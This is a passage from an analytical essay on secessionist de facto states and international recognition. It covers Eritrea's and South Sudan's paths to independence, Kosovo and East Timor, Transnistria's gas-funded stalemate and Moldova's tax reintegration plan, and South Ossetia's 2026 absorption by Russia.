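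Papua New Guinea kept to the letter of the agreement by allowing the referendum and putting the result to parliament. Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence* observes that many Bougainvilleans will nevertheless feel that it has not honoured their vote. Both governments had promised in June 2025 to return to talks whatever parliament decided, and neither has threatened force. If Bougainville becomes independent after Marape's 15 years, in about 2041, coders will have to decide whether its return in 2001 ended its de facto statehood or interrupted it for 40 years.

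## Eritrea and South Sudan, recognition with the parent state's consent

Ethiopia accepted Eritrea's vote for independence in 1993, and Sudan accepted South Sudan's in 2011, which Papua New Guinea's parliament refused to do for Bougainville. Eritrea and South Sudan each joined the UN within a month of being recognized by their parent state. Among the entities in Florea's data, only these two won general recognition by leaving a state whose borders other governments had accepted.

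### The federation that Ethiopia dissolved

Eritrea was an Italian colony from 1890 until British troops captured it in 1941. The victorious powers could not agree on its future, so in 1950 the UN General Assembly decided to join it to Ethiopia in a federation, which began in 1952. Eritrea had its own elected assembly, flag, police and official languages, while the Ethiopian government controlled defence, foreign affairs and the currency. The United States favoured the arrangement partly because it wanted to keep a radio base in Asmara, the Eritrean capital.

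Nobody enforced the terms of Eritrea's federation with Ethiopia. Emperor Haile Selassie's officials suppressed parties and trade unions and replaced Eritrea's languages with Amharic in government and schools. In November 1962, with Ethiopian troops in the streets, Eritrea's assembly met for the last time and the federation ended. Accounts differ on whether the assembly's members voted. UN lawyers had advised a decade earlier that the General Assembly could take up the matter if anyone broke the terms, but it never did.

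Eritrea had a better legal case than most separatist territories because it had been a separate colony with borders fixed by treaty, and because Ethiopia had broken an arrangement that the UN had designed. But the OAU treated the war as Ethiopia's internal affair for as long as Ethiopia did.

### Thirty years of war with little outside help

The Eritrean Liberation Front began the armed struggle in September 1961, with some help from Arab governments. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) split from it in the early 1970s, and the two fought each other as well as Ethiopia. By 1980 the EPLF was the stronger of the two, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Conflict Between Eritrea and Ethiopia*.

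The rebels came close to winning much earlier. Army officers had overthrown the emperor in 1974 and set up a military government, the Derg, which Mengistu Haile Mariam soon dominated. By the end of 1977 the two fronts held most of Eritrea outside a few besieged towns. The Soviet Union then sent the Derg roughly a billion dollars' worth of weapons, and the EPLF retreated to the mountains around Nakfa in the far north. It held trenches there for a decade while its doctors and mechanics worked in caves and underground shelters.

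The EPLF had no patron. It captured most of its heavy weapons from the Ethiopian army, collected money from Eritreans abroad and brought in food through Sudan. In March 1988 it destroyed a large Ethiopian force at Afabet, and in February 1990 it took the port of Massawa, which cut the army's main sea supply route. By then the Soviet Union was reducing its support for Mengistu.

On 24 May 1991 the 120,000-strong garrison in Asmara surrendered, and the port of Assab fell the next day, according to *The Demise of the Military Government*, a chapter in the Country Studies handbooks written for the US government. The EPLF then controlled all of Eritrea, and its Ethiopian allies entered Addis Ababa on 28 May.

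### Why Addis Ababa agreed to a referendum

Those allies were the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Democratic Front (EPRDF), a coalition built and led by rebels from Tigray, the region next to Eritrea. The EPLF had helped train the Tigrayans in the 1970s. The two movements fell out in 1985, when the EPLF closed the Tigrayans' supply road to Sudan during a famine, but they later reconciled, and EPLF units joined the final advance on Addis Ababa.

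The EPLF proposed an internationally supervised referendum in 1980, but the Derg rejected it out of hand. Ethiopia's new leaders accepted one within weeks of taking power. According to Country Studies, they secured approval at a conference in July 1991 for a deal under which Ethiopia could use Assab as a free port and Eritrea would hold its referendum within two years.

The Tigrayan leaders had several reasons to accept Eritrea's independence. They had long argued that Ethiopia's peoples had a right to self-determination, including secession, and they owed the EPLF a debt. They also had no means of keeping Eritrea, because the old army had dissolved and the EPLF had one of the strongest forces in the region. Their treatment of other separatists suggests that this last reason weighed heavily. The new government persuaded them to stay in Ethiopia by offering them a share of power, according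 to a report held by Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library. None of these movements controlled its homeland as the EPLF did.

Many Ethiopians opposed the decision. In January 1993 police in Addis Ababa fired on students protesting against the referendum and killed at least one. The government had not won an election, so its opponents could say it had no right to give away a province and the country's whole coastline.

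The EPLF could have declared independence in May 1991, but it set up a provisional government and waited two years for a referendum. It lost little by waiting, because it kept its army and all its territory. In December 1991 Ethiopia's president, Meles Zenawi, wrote to the UN that his government accepted the referendum, and a year later the General Assembly agreed to send observers.

Eritreans voted on 23–25 April 1993, with 99.8% in favour of independence. The official count was 1,098,015 for and 1,825 against, according to Hedgait's *The United Nations and the Independence of Eritrea* (2018), which quotes the UN's history. Africa Confidential reported an official turnout of 98.5%. The EPLF ran the territory and allowed no organised campaign for unity, so the margin may overstate support for independence, but few observers doubted that a large majority wanted it.

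The United States recognised Eritrea less than an hour after the result came through on 27 April, and Italy, Egypt and Sudan quickly did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Independence From Ethiopia OKd by Eritreans*. Ethiopia's council accepted the vote on 29 April, and its foreign ministry formally recognised Eritrea on 4 May, according to Eritrea Focus. The first recognitions thus came slightly before Ethiopia's and relied on its 1991 promise. Eritrea joined the UN on 28 May.

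### Two civil wars in Sudan

Mengistu's fall had the opposite effect on southern Sudan, because he had been the patron of the rebels there.

Britain administered Sudan's mostly Christian and animist south separately from the Arab and Muslim north for much of the colonial period. Southern soldiers mutinied in 1955, a few months before Sudan became independent, and the first civil war lasted until 1972, when an agreement gave the south its own government. Prospectors found oil near the line between north and south in 1978. In 1983, President Jaafar Nimeiri broke the agreement by dividing the south into three regions and imposing Islamic law across the country.

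The second war began that year. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM) and its army, the SPLA, fought under John Garang, who called for a reformed, secular and united Sudan. Garang may have believed in unity, but it was also the only aim that Mengistu, who was fighting Eritrean separatists, was likely to support. Judged by its stated aim, the SPLM of the 1980s fails Florea's second criterion because it did not seek separation.

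When Mengistu fled in May 1991, the SPLA lost its bases, its radio station and its main source of weapons. Three months later a senior commander, Riek Machar, tried to depose Garang. Machar wanted independence for the south, but his faction soon accepted weapons from the Sudanese government. In November 1991 his fighters, mostly from the Nuer people, killed around 2,000 civilians near Bor, the home area of Garang's Dinka. Over the next three years the government recovered most of the towns it had lost.

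The split was larger than Karuna's in Sri Lanka, but it did not destroy the SPLA. Uganda, Ethiopia and Eritrea began arming Garang in the mid-1990s because Sudan was supporting Islamist and rebel groups in their countries. The SPLA could also retreat across a land border, which the Tigers could not. The SPLA and the government then fought to a stalemate. Estimates of the war's total deaths reach about two million, mostly from hunger and disease, though nobody counted them reliably.

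Machar made a separate peace with the government in 1997. The government promised the south a referendum after four years but never held it, and Machar rejoined Garang in 2002.

### An interim period with two armies

Sudan's government and the SPLM signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement on 9 January 2005. It provided for a six-year interim period, from July 2005 to July 2011, with a southern referendum six months before the end. During this period the SPLM would govern the south and hold a minority of posts in the national government in Khartoum, and the south would receive half the net revenue from its oil. Both sides promised to try to make unity attractive to southern voters.

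The government had broken a similar promise of a referendum to Machar, but this time the other side kept its army. The SPLA withdrew from the north, but oil money funded it, and by 2011 it was buying tanks. If Khartoum had cancelled the vote, it would have faced a richer and better-armed opponent than the one it had failed to defeat by 2005. The Sudanese agreement also made the referendum result binding, unlike the Bougainville agreement.

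Garang died in a helicopter crash three weeks after the interim period began. His successor, Salva Kiir, was much less interested in a united Sudan. The national government did little to persuade southerners to stay, so by 2010 almost everyone expected them to choose independence. It was unclear whether Khartoum would allow it.

### Pressure on Khartoum

The Sudanese army had not lost the war when the government signed the peace agreement. It still held Juba, the largest southern town, and the government's oil income had been rising since exports began in 1999. Foreign pressure therefore explains more of the outcome in Sudan than in Ethiopia.

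The United States had listed Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, imposed broad sanctions in 1997 and fired missiles at a factory near Khartoum in 1998. After September 2001, Sudan's leaders had reason to fear worse. President Bush appointed an envoy, and in 2002 Congress passed a law threatening further sanctions if Khartoum did not negotiate in good faith. American Christian groups, which saw the war as persecution of fellow believers, had lobbied hard for the law. A Kenyan general, Lazaro Sumbeiywo, led the talks in Kenya on behalf of a bloc of East African governments. In July 2002 the two sides reached the central bargain, which let the north keep Islamic law and the south vote on leaving.

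In late 2010 the United States offered to take Sudan off the terrorism list if it allowed the vote and respected the result. President Omar al-Bashir, whom the International Criminal Court had charged with genocide in Darfur, flew to Juba days before polling began and said he would accept whatever southerners chose. Some members of his party were glad to lose the south, since a smaller Sudan would be more uniformly Muslim and easier for them to rule. Sudan would still give up the southern wells that produced about three-quarters of its oil, but Khartoum would keep the pipeline and the port, and expected to charge for their use.

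Southerners voted in January 2011, and 98.8% chose independence. Sudan recognised the new state on 8 July, the day before it became independent, and South Sudan became the UN's 193rd member on 14 July. New fighting broke out in two northern border states that summer, and the United States did not give Khartoum its reward, removal from the terrorism list, until December 2020.

### Did consent matter, or only defeat and pressure?

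Neither Ethiopia nor Sudan gave up territory freely. A sceptic could say that their consent was a formality, and that Eritrea was recognised because the EPLF had won the war and South Sudan because of American policy.

Somaliland is the best evidence that military victory alone did not secure Eritrea's recognition. Its rebels had also defeated the parent state's army, and they declared independence on 18 May 1991, six days before the EPLF entered Asmara. Like Eritrea, Somaliland had been a separate colony, under Britain, and it later held a referendum that produced an overwhelming majority for independence. But Ethiopia had a new government that could give Eritrea up, while Somalia had no effective government, and those that followed have refused to let Somaliland go. Eritrea had a UN seat after two years, while Somaliland waited 34 for its first recognition by a UN member. The comparison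 is not perfect, because Eritrea also had American support and a grievance that the UN had helped create. However, victory was not enough for Nagorno-Karabakh's Armenians either. They won their war in 1994, and no UN member ever recognised them.

Once Ethiopia agreed to Eritrea's independence, other governments could recognize it without breaking any rule on borders or setting a precedent that separatists elsewhere could use against an unwilling parent state. African governments that had refused to discuss Eritrea for 30 years could accept its independence at no risk to themselves.

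The table shows when each of six territories escaped its parent state's control, when that state agreed to its independence, and when the territory joined the UN.

| Territory | Out of the other state's control | That state's agreement | UN seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1971 | 1974 | 1974 |
| Eritrea | 1991 | Promised in 1991, confirmed in 1993 | 1993 |
| Somaliland | 1991 | None | None |
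| East Timor | 1999 | 1999 | 2002 |
| Kosovo | 1999 | None | None |
| South Sudan | 2005 | Promised in 2005, confirmed in 2011 | 2011 |

Bangladesh shows the limits of the rule. Indian troops helped it defeat Pakistan in December 1971, and dozens of governments recognised it within months, long before Pakistan did. China, Pakistan's ally, vetoed Bangladesh's application to the UN in 1972. Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in February 1974, and Bangladesh was a UN member by September. Many states will sometimes recognise a secession without the parent state's consent when it looks irreversible, but Bangladesh joined the UN only after Pakistan agreed.

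These six are well-known cases, not a random sample. They fit the view that separatists today almost always need the parent state's consent to gain general recognition, and that they get that consent mainly through victory or strong foreign pressure.

### Kosovo, recognised without Serbia's consent

American backing is not enough to get a state into the UN. Kosovo has that backing and had far more military help than either Eritrea or South Sudan, but it is not a member. Serbia removed the autonomy of Kosovo, whose people are mostly ethnic Albanians, in 1989. A guerrilla war followed in the late 1990s, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until Yugoslav forces withdrew from Kosovo. The UN then took over Kosovo's administration under a Security Council resolution that also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity.

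Martti Ahtisaari, who had mediated in Aceh, proposed independence for Kosovo under international supervision in 2007. Serbia refused, and Russia made clear it would block the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo declared independence anyway in February 2008, and the United States recognised it the next day. More than 100 governments have since recognised it, though Serbia says some have withdrawn recognition.

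A new UN member needs at least nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto, then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Russia and China both oppose Kosovo's membership, so recognition by more of the smaller states cannot secure its admission. Kosovo has found it easier to join bodies without a veto. It joined the IMF and the World Bank in 2009, but in 2015 it fell three votes short of joining UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

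Serbia's consent would remove most of Russia's grounds for vetoing Kosovo's UN membership, but it would not be easy to get because so many people and institutions in Serbia could block it. Serbia's constitution describes Kosovo as part of Serbia, and few Serbian politicians would risk being blamed for giving it up. In 2023 Serbia's president verbally accepted, but did not sign, a European Union plan under which Serbia would stop objecting to Kosovo's membership of international organisations. Later that year the Serbian government told the EU that it would not accept Kosovo in the UN.

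Defenders of Kosovo's independence argue that it is a special case because Serbia had forfeited its claim by mistreating the population, and the UN had already removed Serbian rule. Opponents reply that every separatist movement can claim to be a special case. Six months after Kosovo declared independence, Russia used it as a precedent for recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

### East Timor's different legal status

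Legally, East Timor did not need to secede from Indonesia. It was a Portuguese colony when Indonesia invaded in December 1975, and the UN never accepted the annexation that followed. Australia was the only Western government to formally recognise the annexation. Most others still regarded Portugal as the legal administrator of a territory that had not yet been able to choose its own status, so the rule protecting a state's borders did not cover Indonesia's control of it.

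Despite that stronger legal position, East Timor came no closer to independence for 24 years, until Indonesia's government changed its mind. Suharto fell in 1998 during an economic crisis, and his successor, B. J. Habibie, decided that the territory was more of a burden than a benefit. In May 1999 Indonesia and Portugal agreed to let the UN organise a vote. On 30 August, 78.5% of voters chose independence by rejecting autonomy within Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than 1,000 people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings. The United States cut military ties, and lenders threatened to withhold money that Indonesia badly needed. Habibie admitted an Australian-led force in September, and the Indonesian assembly gave up the country's claim to the territory the next month.

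Indonesia's consent was therefore necessary in practice, though not legally required. East Timor is hard to count as a de facto state, however, because Florea's criteria exclude colonial possessions and the Timorese guerrillas governed very few people from about 1979.

Four de facto states have won general recognition since 1945, or two if East Timor and Kosovo are excluded. Two cases in roughly 1,080 state-years is a rate of about 0.2% a year, or a little under 2% a decade. The chance is probably even lower for a separatist government whose parent state has neither lost the war nor come under heavy foreign pressure.

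### Eritrea's wars with Ethiopia

Ethiopia agreed to Eritrea's independence before the two governments settled where the border ran, who was a citizen of which country, or how they would trade. They expected to resolve these questions through their friendship as former allies. In 1997 Eritrea introduced its own currency, and Ethiopia began demanding dollars for much of their trade. In May 1998 Eritrean troops occupied the small town of Badme after a skirmish nearby.

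The war lasted two years and killed an estimated 70,000 to 100,000 people, many of them in assaults on trenches. Ethiopia expelled about 75,000 people of Eritrean origin. Its officials treated those who had registered to vote in the 1993 referendum as foreigners, although Ethiopia had accepted that vote.

In May 2000 the Ethiopian army broke through Eritrean lines and occupied a large part of western Eritrea. It then stopped advancing, and a peace agreement signed in Algiers that December left Eritrea's independence intact. Recognition may have helped, since Ethiopia was fighting a UN member and said that it wanted only its own land back. Azerbaijan, by contrast, could retake Nagorno-Karabakh as part of its own territory. But Ethiopian troops were also tired and far from their bases, so recognition may not have been decisive.

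A boundary commission awarded the town of Badme to Eritrea in April 2002, but Ethiopia kept control of it for years, according to Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026). The two governments made peace only in 2018, under Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. They fought together against Tigrayan forces from 2020 to 2022, then fell out over how that war ended. Eritrea has since moved closer to its old Tigrayan enemies, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026).

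Ethiopia also regrets the loss of its coast. It stopped using Assab in 1998 and is now the world's most populous landlocked country. ABC News' *Ethiopia again demands access to the Red Sea* (2026) reported that Abiy promised to work for an outlet to the Red Sea when he was sworn in for a third term in October 2026.

Relations collapsed that autumn. Tigrayan fighters began an offensive against the Ethiopian government on 23 September. On 1 October Ethiopia ordered its embassy in Asmara to close and expelled ten Eritrean diplomats, and Eritrea broke off relations, according to Reuters' *Eritrea severs diplomatic ties with Ethiopia* (2026). On 1 November a Vatican news agency reported infantry combat between the two armies and called it an undeclared war, according to allAfrica's *C'est désormais la guerre entre l'Éthiopie et l'Érythrée* (2026). On 18 November, however, Reuters' *Ethiopia and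 Eritrea amass forces along border, heightening war fears, sources say* (2026) described two armies within striking distance of each other and fears of outright war. Residents near Badme heard drone strikes and artillery that night, according to allAfrica's *Overnight Drone, Artillery Strikes Reported Around Badme Amid Ethiopian, Eritrean Military Buildup* (2026).

Abiy told parliament on 26 November that Ethiopia would not invade Eritrea to gain access to the sea, but he accused it of arming his enemies. Eritrea's foreign ministry replied the same day that Ethiopia was using diplomacy to hide its territorial ambitions (allAfrica, *Eritrea Accuses Ethiopia of Using Maritime Diplomacy to 'Camouflage Its Irredentist Ambitions'*, 2026).

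Independence did not bring Eritreans political freedom. The same movement has ruled since 1991 without holding a general election or putting a constitution into force, and it keeps many citizens in military service for most of their working lives.

### South Sudan's civil war

South Sudan's worst war since independence has been internal. The country fought Sudan briefly in 2012 over oil and the border, after shutting down its own wells in a dispute over pipeline fees. The civil war began in December 2013, when fighting broke out in Juba between soldiers loyal to President Kiir and those loyal to Machar, whom Kiir had dismissed as vice-president that July. It spread along much the same lines as in 1991, with Dinka and Nuer civilians among the main victims. By 2018 the war had caused an estimated 380,000 deaths, about half of them from violence.

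The long struggle against Khartoum had given southern leaders a reason to postpone their own disputes. Recognition removed that reason and made the presidency more valuable, because its holder now controlled the oil income and represented the country abroad. The SPLM had also bought off rival commanders during the interim period by putting their fighters on the army's payroll without breaking up their units. When oil production stopped in 2012, the government had much less money to keep these commanders loyal.

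Kiir and Machar signed a peace deal in 2018 and formed a unity government in 2020. Fighting escalated again in early 2025, and Kiir's government put Machar under house arrest that March. He is on trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity and denies the charges, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026). A caretaker administration replaced the unity government in September 2026.

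South Sudan has never held a national election as an independent country. At the end of October, allAfrica's *South Sudan Wants to Hold Elections in December* (2026) noted that Kiir's circle had repeatedly insisted one would take place on 22 December 2026. Two weeks later, the election commission postponed it to 11 February 2027 without giving a reason. The commission announced the change on the day voter registration was due to begin, when it had still not published where people could register.

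## Transnistria and South Ossetia, frozen conflict and absorption by the patron

Unlike Ethiopia, which accepted Eritrea's independence, Moldova has never agreed to let Transnistria go, but it has not tried to retake it by force since 1992. Transnistria has therefore lasted for more than three decades without recognition or military defeat. South Ossetia, which broke away from Georgia at about the same time and also has Russia as its patron, had a long frozen conflict too, but in 2026 a Russian administrator became its president. Northern Cyprus, which Turkey protects, has been more stable than either.

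### How the fighting in Moldova stopped

Transnistria is a narrow strip between the Dniester river and Ukraine. It has much of Moldova's heavy industry and the country's largest power station. Moldovans, Russians and Ukrainians each make up roughly a third of the population. In 1989 Soviet Moldova made Moldovan, which is essentially Romanian, the state language, and many Russian speakers feared that Moldova would soon join Romania. Factory managers and local officials led the resistance and proclaimed a separate republic in September 1990.

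Fighting in the spring and early summer of 1992 killed up to about 1,000 people. Russia had inherited a Soviet army based in the region. Some of that army's weapons reached the separatists, and in June its artillery helped them defeat Moldovan forces. Moldova and Russia signed a ceasefire on 21 July, and Russian, Moldovan and Transnistrian soldiers have policed it together since.

In 1999 Russia promised to withdraw its troops from Transnistria by the end of 2002, but it still has about 1,500 there, many of them local men with Russian passports. Some are peacekeepers, and others guard a depot with about 20,000 tonnes of old ammunition. The troops could not hold off a capable army for long, but any attack on them would risk war with Russia.

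Moldova also had less reason to attack than Croatia or Azerbaijan. Most of the people who fled in 1992 soon went home, so no large group of refugees was demanding the land back. Moldova was one of Europe's poorest countries and spent very little on its army, and its voters worried far more about jobs and prices than about Transnistria.

### King's argument about stalemate

In *The Benefits of Ethnic War*, the political scientist Charles King (2001) argued that Transnistria, South Ossetia, Abkhazia and Nagorno-Karabakh had outlasted years of mediation because the winners of these wars had turned wartime profits into state institutions, and powerful people on both sides gained from leaving things as they were. He identified four supports for these states: the money to be made where governments are weak, outside help, heroic accounts of the war, and the complicity of the parent state's officials.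 King cited an estimate that goods worth $60–70 million a year came through the mountain tunnel from Russia into South Ossetia, where the official budget was about $1 million.

If King is right, a mediator who proposes autonomy is offering separatist leaders less than they already have. The leaders would lose their customs posts and their control of local business, and some officials in the parent state would lose their income from smuggling. Ordinary residents suffer most from the stalemate but have little influence over the talks.

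Transnistria fits this account well, mainly because of gas. For decades Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, supplied the territory without collecting payment. The separatist government sold the gas cheaply to homes and factories and kept the money, while Gazprom charged the debt to Moldova's national gas company, which Gazprom partly owned. Transnistria's power station burned some of the gas and sold electricity to the rest of Moldova, which got most of its electricity from there. Moldovan consumers got cheap power and helped pay for the separatist state.

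The main local beneficiary was Sheriff, a company that two former security officers founded in 1993. It owns supermarkets, petrol stations and a football club that plays in Moldova's national league. Its political party holds every seat in Transnistria's legislature, according to Transitions' *Annexation by Appointment?* (2026). Sheriff has benefited from Russian gas, but it also needs Moldovan export papers and European customers. It could lose its local monopoly under full reunification, or its foreign markets if Russia annexed Transnistria.

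The negotiations changed little about this arrangement. In 2003 a Russian envoy, Dmitry Kozak, proposed a federation in which Transnistria could have blocked important national laws, with Russian troops staying until 2020. Moldova's president initialled the plan but refused to sign it after street protests and Western objections. Later talks also included Ukraine and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, with the EU and the United States as observers. They produced agreements on number plates, university diplomas and farmers' access to their fields, which made the division easier to live with but left the territory's status unresolved. The full group has not met since 2019.

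King's argument has a weakness, because someone profits from almost any long stalemate, whether or not the profits cause it. The commitment problem could also explain why Transnistria's leaders refused to disarm, and Russia could have blocked a deal even if they had wanted one. Events in Georgia suggest that removing the profits is not enough to produce a settlement. In 2004 the Georgian government closed a huge market on the edge of South Ossetia where Georgians and Ossetians traded smuggled goods. Fighting that summer killed more than a dozen Georgian soldiers, and South Ossetia became more dependent on Russia.

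### The gas cut-off of January 2025

Transnistria's economy faced a similar shock on 1 January 2025. Ukraine had let its gas transit contract with Russia expire, and Gazprom stopped supplying Moldova the same day, citing debts that Moldova disputed. Gazprom could have sent gas through Turkey and the Balkans but chose not to. Many Moldovan officials believed that Russia wanted to cause a crisis before their parliamentary election that year. If so, Russia was willing to leave Transnistria, its own client, without heating.

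Homes in Transnistria lost heating and hot water in midwinter, nearly all factories outside the food industry stopped, and the authorities cut the electricity for hours a day. The rest of Moldova bought power at higher prices, mostly from Romania, and Transnistria's power station lost its main customer. The EU paid for ten days of emergency gas in February and offered a larger amount of aid with conditions. Transnistria's leaders turned it down and accepted gas that a Hungarian company delivered and Russia financed.

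Russia was still paying to heat Transnistria's homes in late 2026, according to Voxeurop's *Transnistria already trades like an EU member*. But the supply was no longer effectively unlimited, and Transitions describes growing strain among the territory's rulers. The cut-off only partly tests King's argument, because although Transnistria survived losing much of the income that had made the stalemate profitable, Russia gave it enough to keep going.

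Trade has also tied Transnistria to the EU. Its firms can register in Moldova and export under Moldova's trade agreement with the EU, which has covered them since 2016. PRO TV Chișinău's *Regiunea transnistreană, tot mai dependentă de UE* (November 2026) reported, citing an analysis in a Polish newspaper, that 83% of the territory's exports went to the EU. Russia cannot easily replace that market because it has no border with Transnistria, and Ukraine closed its border with the territory after the 2022 invasion.

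### Moldova's plan to reunite by taxation

Moldova has used this dependence to start bringing Transnistria into its tax system. On 1 September 2026 it began taxing imports by the territory's businesses, starting with alcohol, tobacco, perfume, furs, jewellery and some vehicles. Moldpres' *Moldovan deputy PM for reintegration says harmonization of tax regime to continue* lists the later stages: certain raw materials and oil products in January 2027, then natural gas, electricity, phones and computers in April. By 2030 Transnistrian importers should pay the same taxes as everyone else in Moldova.

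The Moldovan government plans to spend money on reintegration through a new Convergence Fund from 1 January 2027. The fund could pay for infrastructure, education and public services, according to Moldpres' *Convergence fund for Transnistrian region expected to finance infrastructure*. Urușciuc reports in *Cum va funcționa Fondul de convergență și cum vor fi folosiți banii* that the separatist authorities accuse Moldova of imposing "economic restrictions" and are preparing a protest.

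The first month brought in less than the government had expected, because imports into the territory fell in September. Radio Europa Liberă's *Scenarii pentru Fondul de Convergență* found that experts expected imports to recover. Valeriu Chiveri, the deputy prime minister in charge of reintegration, had said on the second day that the amount did not matter. He was partly right, because if Transnistrian companies get used to paying taxes to Moldova, the separatist government will lose one of the main functions of a state, even if the sums are small.

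This plan carries less risk of violence than Georgia's closure of the smuggling market did in 2004. Moldova is phasing in the taxes over more than three years, and legal trade through Moldova remains open. Russia also has far fewer ways to send soldiers to Transnistria than it had for South Ossetia. But higher taxes could raise prices for residents, who might blame Moldova.

The plan does not remove the Russian troops, whose presence President Maia Sandu called the biggest obstacle to a settlement in a November 2026 interview. She also said more Transnistrian residents were coming to the rest of Moldova to work and take Moldovan citizenship, partly because Russia was giving the territory less support (Moldpres, *Chișinău authorities seek peaceful solution to Transnistrian conflict*). Transnistria could therefore lose its workers, revenue and reasons for separation long before anyone signs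 an agreement, which would make its end hard to date.

Russia may still try to influence who succeeds Transnistria's leader, Vadim Krasnoselsky, who cannot run again when the territory votes on 13 December 2026. PRO TV Chișinău's *Cursa pentru conducerea regiunii transnistrene a început* (2026) reports that the first candidate to register was Vitalii Neagu, a deputy prime minister nominated by an organisation headed by Krasnoselsky. According to Transitions, Russia might press for a more obedient local successor but is unlikely to do as it did in South Ossetia and send one of its own officials.

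### South Ossetia's long wait to join Russia

South Ossetia lies on the southern side of the Caucasus mountains, while most Ossetians live on the northern side, in the Russian republic of North Ossetia. A war with Georgia ended in June 1992 with a ceasefire and Russian peacekeepers. In a referendum that year, 99.89% of voters backed union with Russia (Ilario 2026, *Russia and South Ossetia Move Toward de facto Union*), but Russia did not take up the offer.

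The frozen conflict became a war again in August 2008. After weeks of clashes, Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia's capital, Tskhinvali. Russia drove them out within days and advanced well into Georgia. Later that month, it recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states. An inquiry commissioned by the EU later found that Georgia's attack had started the war without legal justification, but that Russia had provoked Georgia for years and that its response had gone far beyond reasonable defence.

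*The danger lurking in Russia's frozen wars* (Pachuashvili, 2026) argues from Georgia's experience that freezing a conflict without proper security guarantees only postpones the fighting. The 2008 war supports this, as do the renewed wars in Chechnya and Sri Lanka. Transnistria is a partial exception because it has had no such guarantees and has seen no major fighting since 1992.

After 2008 Russia built a permanent base in South Ossetia and funded most of the territory's budget. Transitions reports that about 90% of the roughly 56,000 residents hold Russian citizenship. In 2017 Russia absorbed part of the territory's army into its own. Local leaders repeatedly proposed a vote on joining Russia. President Anatoly Bibilov announced one in 2022, but he lost that year's election, and his successor, Alan Gagloev, cancelled it.

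### A president from Moscow

On 9 May 2026 Gagloev and President Vladimir Putin signed a treaty to coordinate foreign, defence and security policy, bring South Ossetia's laws closer to Russia's, and gradually merge energy, transport and communications networks. The treaty also provides for steps towards a common economic space, with shared rules for foreign borrowing and investment, according to JAMnews' *'De facto annexation'*.

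The treaty's rules on public office had the quickest effect. They let citizens of each side hold government posts in the other. South Ossetia's constitution normally requires a presidential candidate to have lived there for the previous ten years, but under the treaty, residence in Russia could count. Within four months, Marat Kambolov, a Russian official born in North Ossetia, went from adviser to elected president.

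| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | The treaty takes effect |
| 27 May | Gagloev makes Kambolov his adviser, responsible for carrying out the treaty |
| 16 June | Parliament unanimously approves Kambolov as prime minister |
| 23 June | Gagloev resigns to become an aide to Putin, and Kambolov becomes acting president |
| 18 September | Kambolov wins the presidential election |

Kambolov had been Russia's deputy education minister and had run a large state research institute, but he had no political following in South Ossetia. Putin endorsed him in July, as did most parties in the local parliament, including one nominally in opposition. Official results gave him 84.95% of the vote on a turnout of 82.65%, and the runner-up, an employee of the local state guard service, got 3.82%, according to The Messenger's *Kambolov Declared Winner of Tskhinvali 'Presidential Vote,' West Condemns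 Process* (2026). The EU called the vote "null and void".

South Ossetia's elections had never been free, because normally only candidates acceptable to Russia could compete. Still, sitting presidents lost in 2017 and 2022. Russia had also placed its own people in the premiership and ministries before. But every earlier president had a local career and local supporters, and so had some interests that differed from Russia's. Kambolov owes his position almost entirely to Moscow. Transitions describes him as acting like an auditor in his first weeks, making surprise inspections and demanding reports on how officials were spending Russian money.

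### Is this annexation?

Georgia's ruling party and opposition both called the treaty de facto annexation, according to Savić's *South Ossetian President Quits to Join Kremlin After Russia Integration Deal* (2026). Tamta Mikeladze, who heads a Georgian research and advocacy group, called it almost complete annexation in JAMnews' *Agreement between so-called South Ossetia and Russia amounts to de facto annexation* (2026). Eurasia Daily Monitor's *South Ossetia and Russia Make Further Steps Toward Annexation* presents the changes as preparation for a formal takeover. It reports that Gagloev said on resigning that his task was to reunite his people with North Ossetia and "Great Russia".

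South Ossetia has not legally become part of Russia. The Russian government denies any plan to annex it and still treats it as a foreign state. Когалов (2026) reports in *Марат Камболов официально вступил в должность президента Южной Осетии* that Marat Kambolov took an oath to defend the republic's sovereignty and independence at his inauguration as president on 30 September.

Russia would also gain little from annexing South Ossetia. It already controls the territory's security and finances, and annexation could wreck its relations with Georgia. The Russian strategist David Gazzati told JAMnews that Georgia is one of Russia's few remaining partners in the region and an important trade route, and that annexation could set off protests in Georgia and push the country back towards the West. Keeping South Ossetia nominally independent also leaves Russia something to bargain with. Since 2020,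 Russia's constitution has banned giving up Russian territory, so an annexed South Ossetia would be much harder to trade away.

Russia recognised the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics" in February 2022, three days before it invaded Ukraine, and formally annexed them that September after staged referendums under occupation. By then it was already at war with Ukraine, so annexation put no working relationship at risk.

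South Ossetia has therefore probably been absorbed by its patron, though not annexed, because a Russian official backed by Putin now runs it through its own institutions. On that reading, it would be only the third de facto state to be absorbed by its patron, after Donetsk and Luhansk. A cautious coder might wait to see whether a local politician wins back the presidency, because South Ossetia still has its own parliament and constitution, and Russia could go back to ruling through local leaders.

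Abkhazia will be harder to absorb in the same way. Its politics are more competitive, and strong public resistance to Russian ownership of land helped bring down its president in 2024. According to Transitions, a president sent from Moscow would probably face much more opposition there than Kambolov did.

### Northern Cyprus since 1974

Turkey has protected Northern Cyprus for half a century without annexing it. Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that shared power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18% of the population. Power-sharing collapsed in violence in December 1963, and many Turkish Cypriots moved into enclaves. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup by Greek Cypriots who wanted to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later and by mid-August held more than a third of the island.

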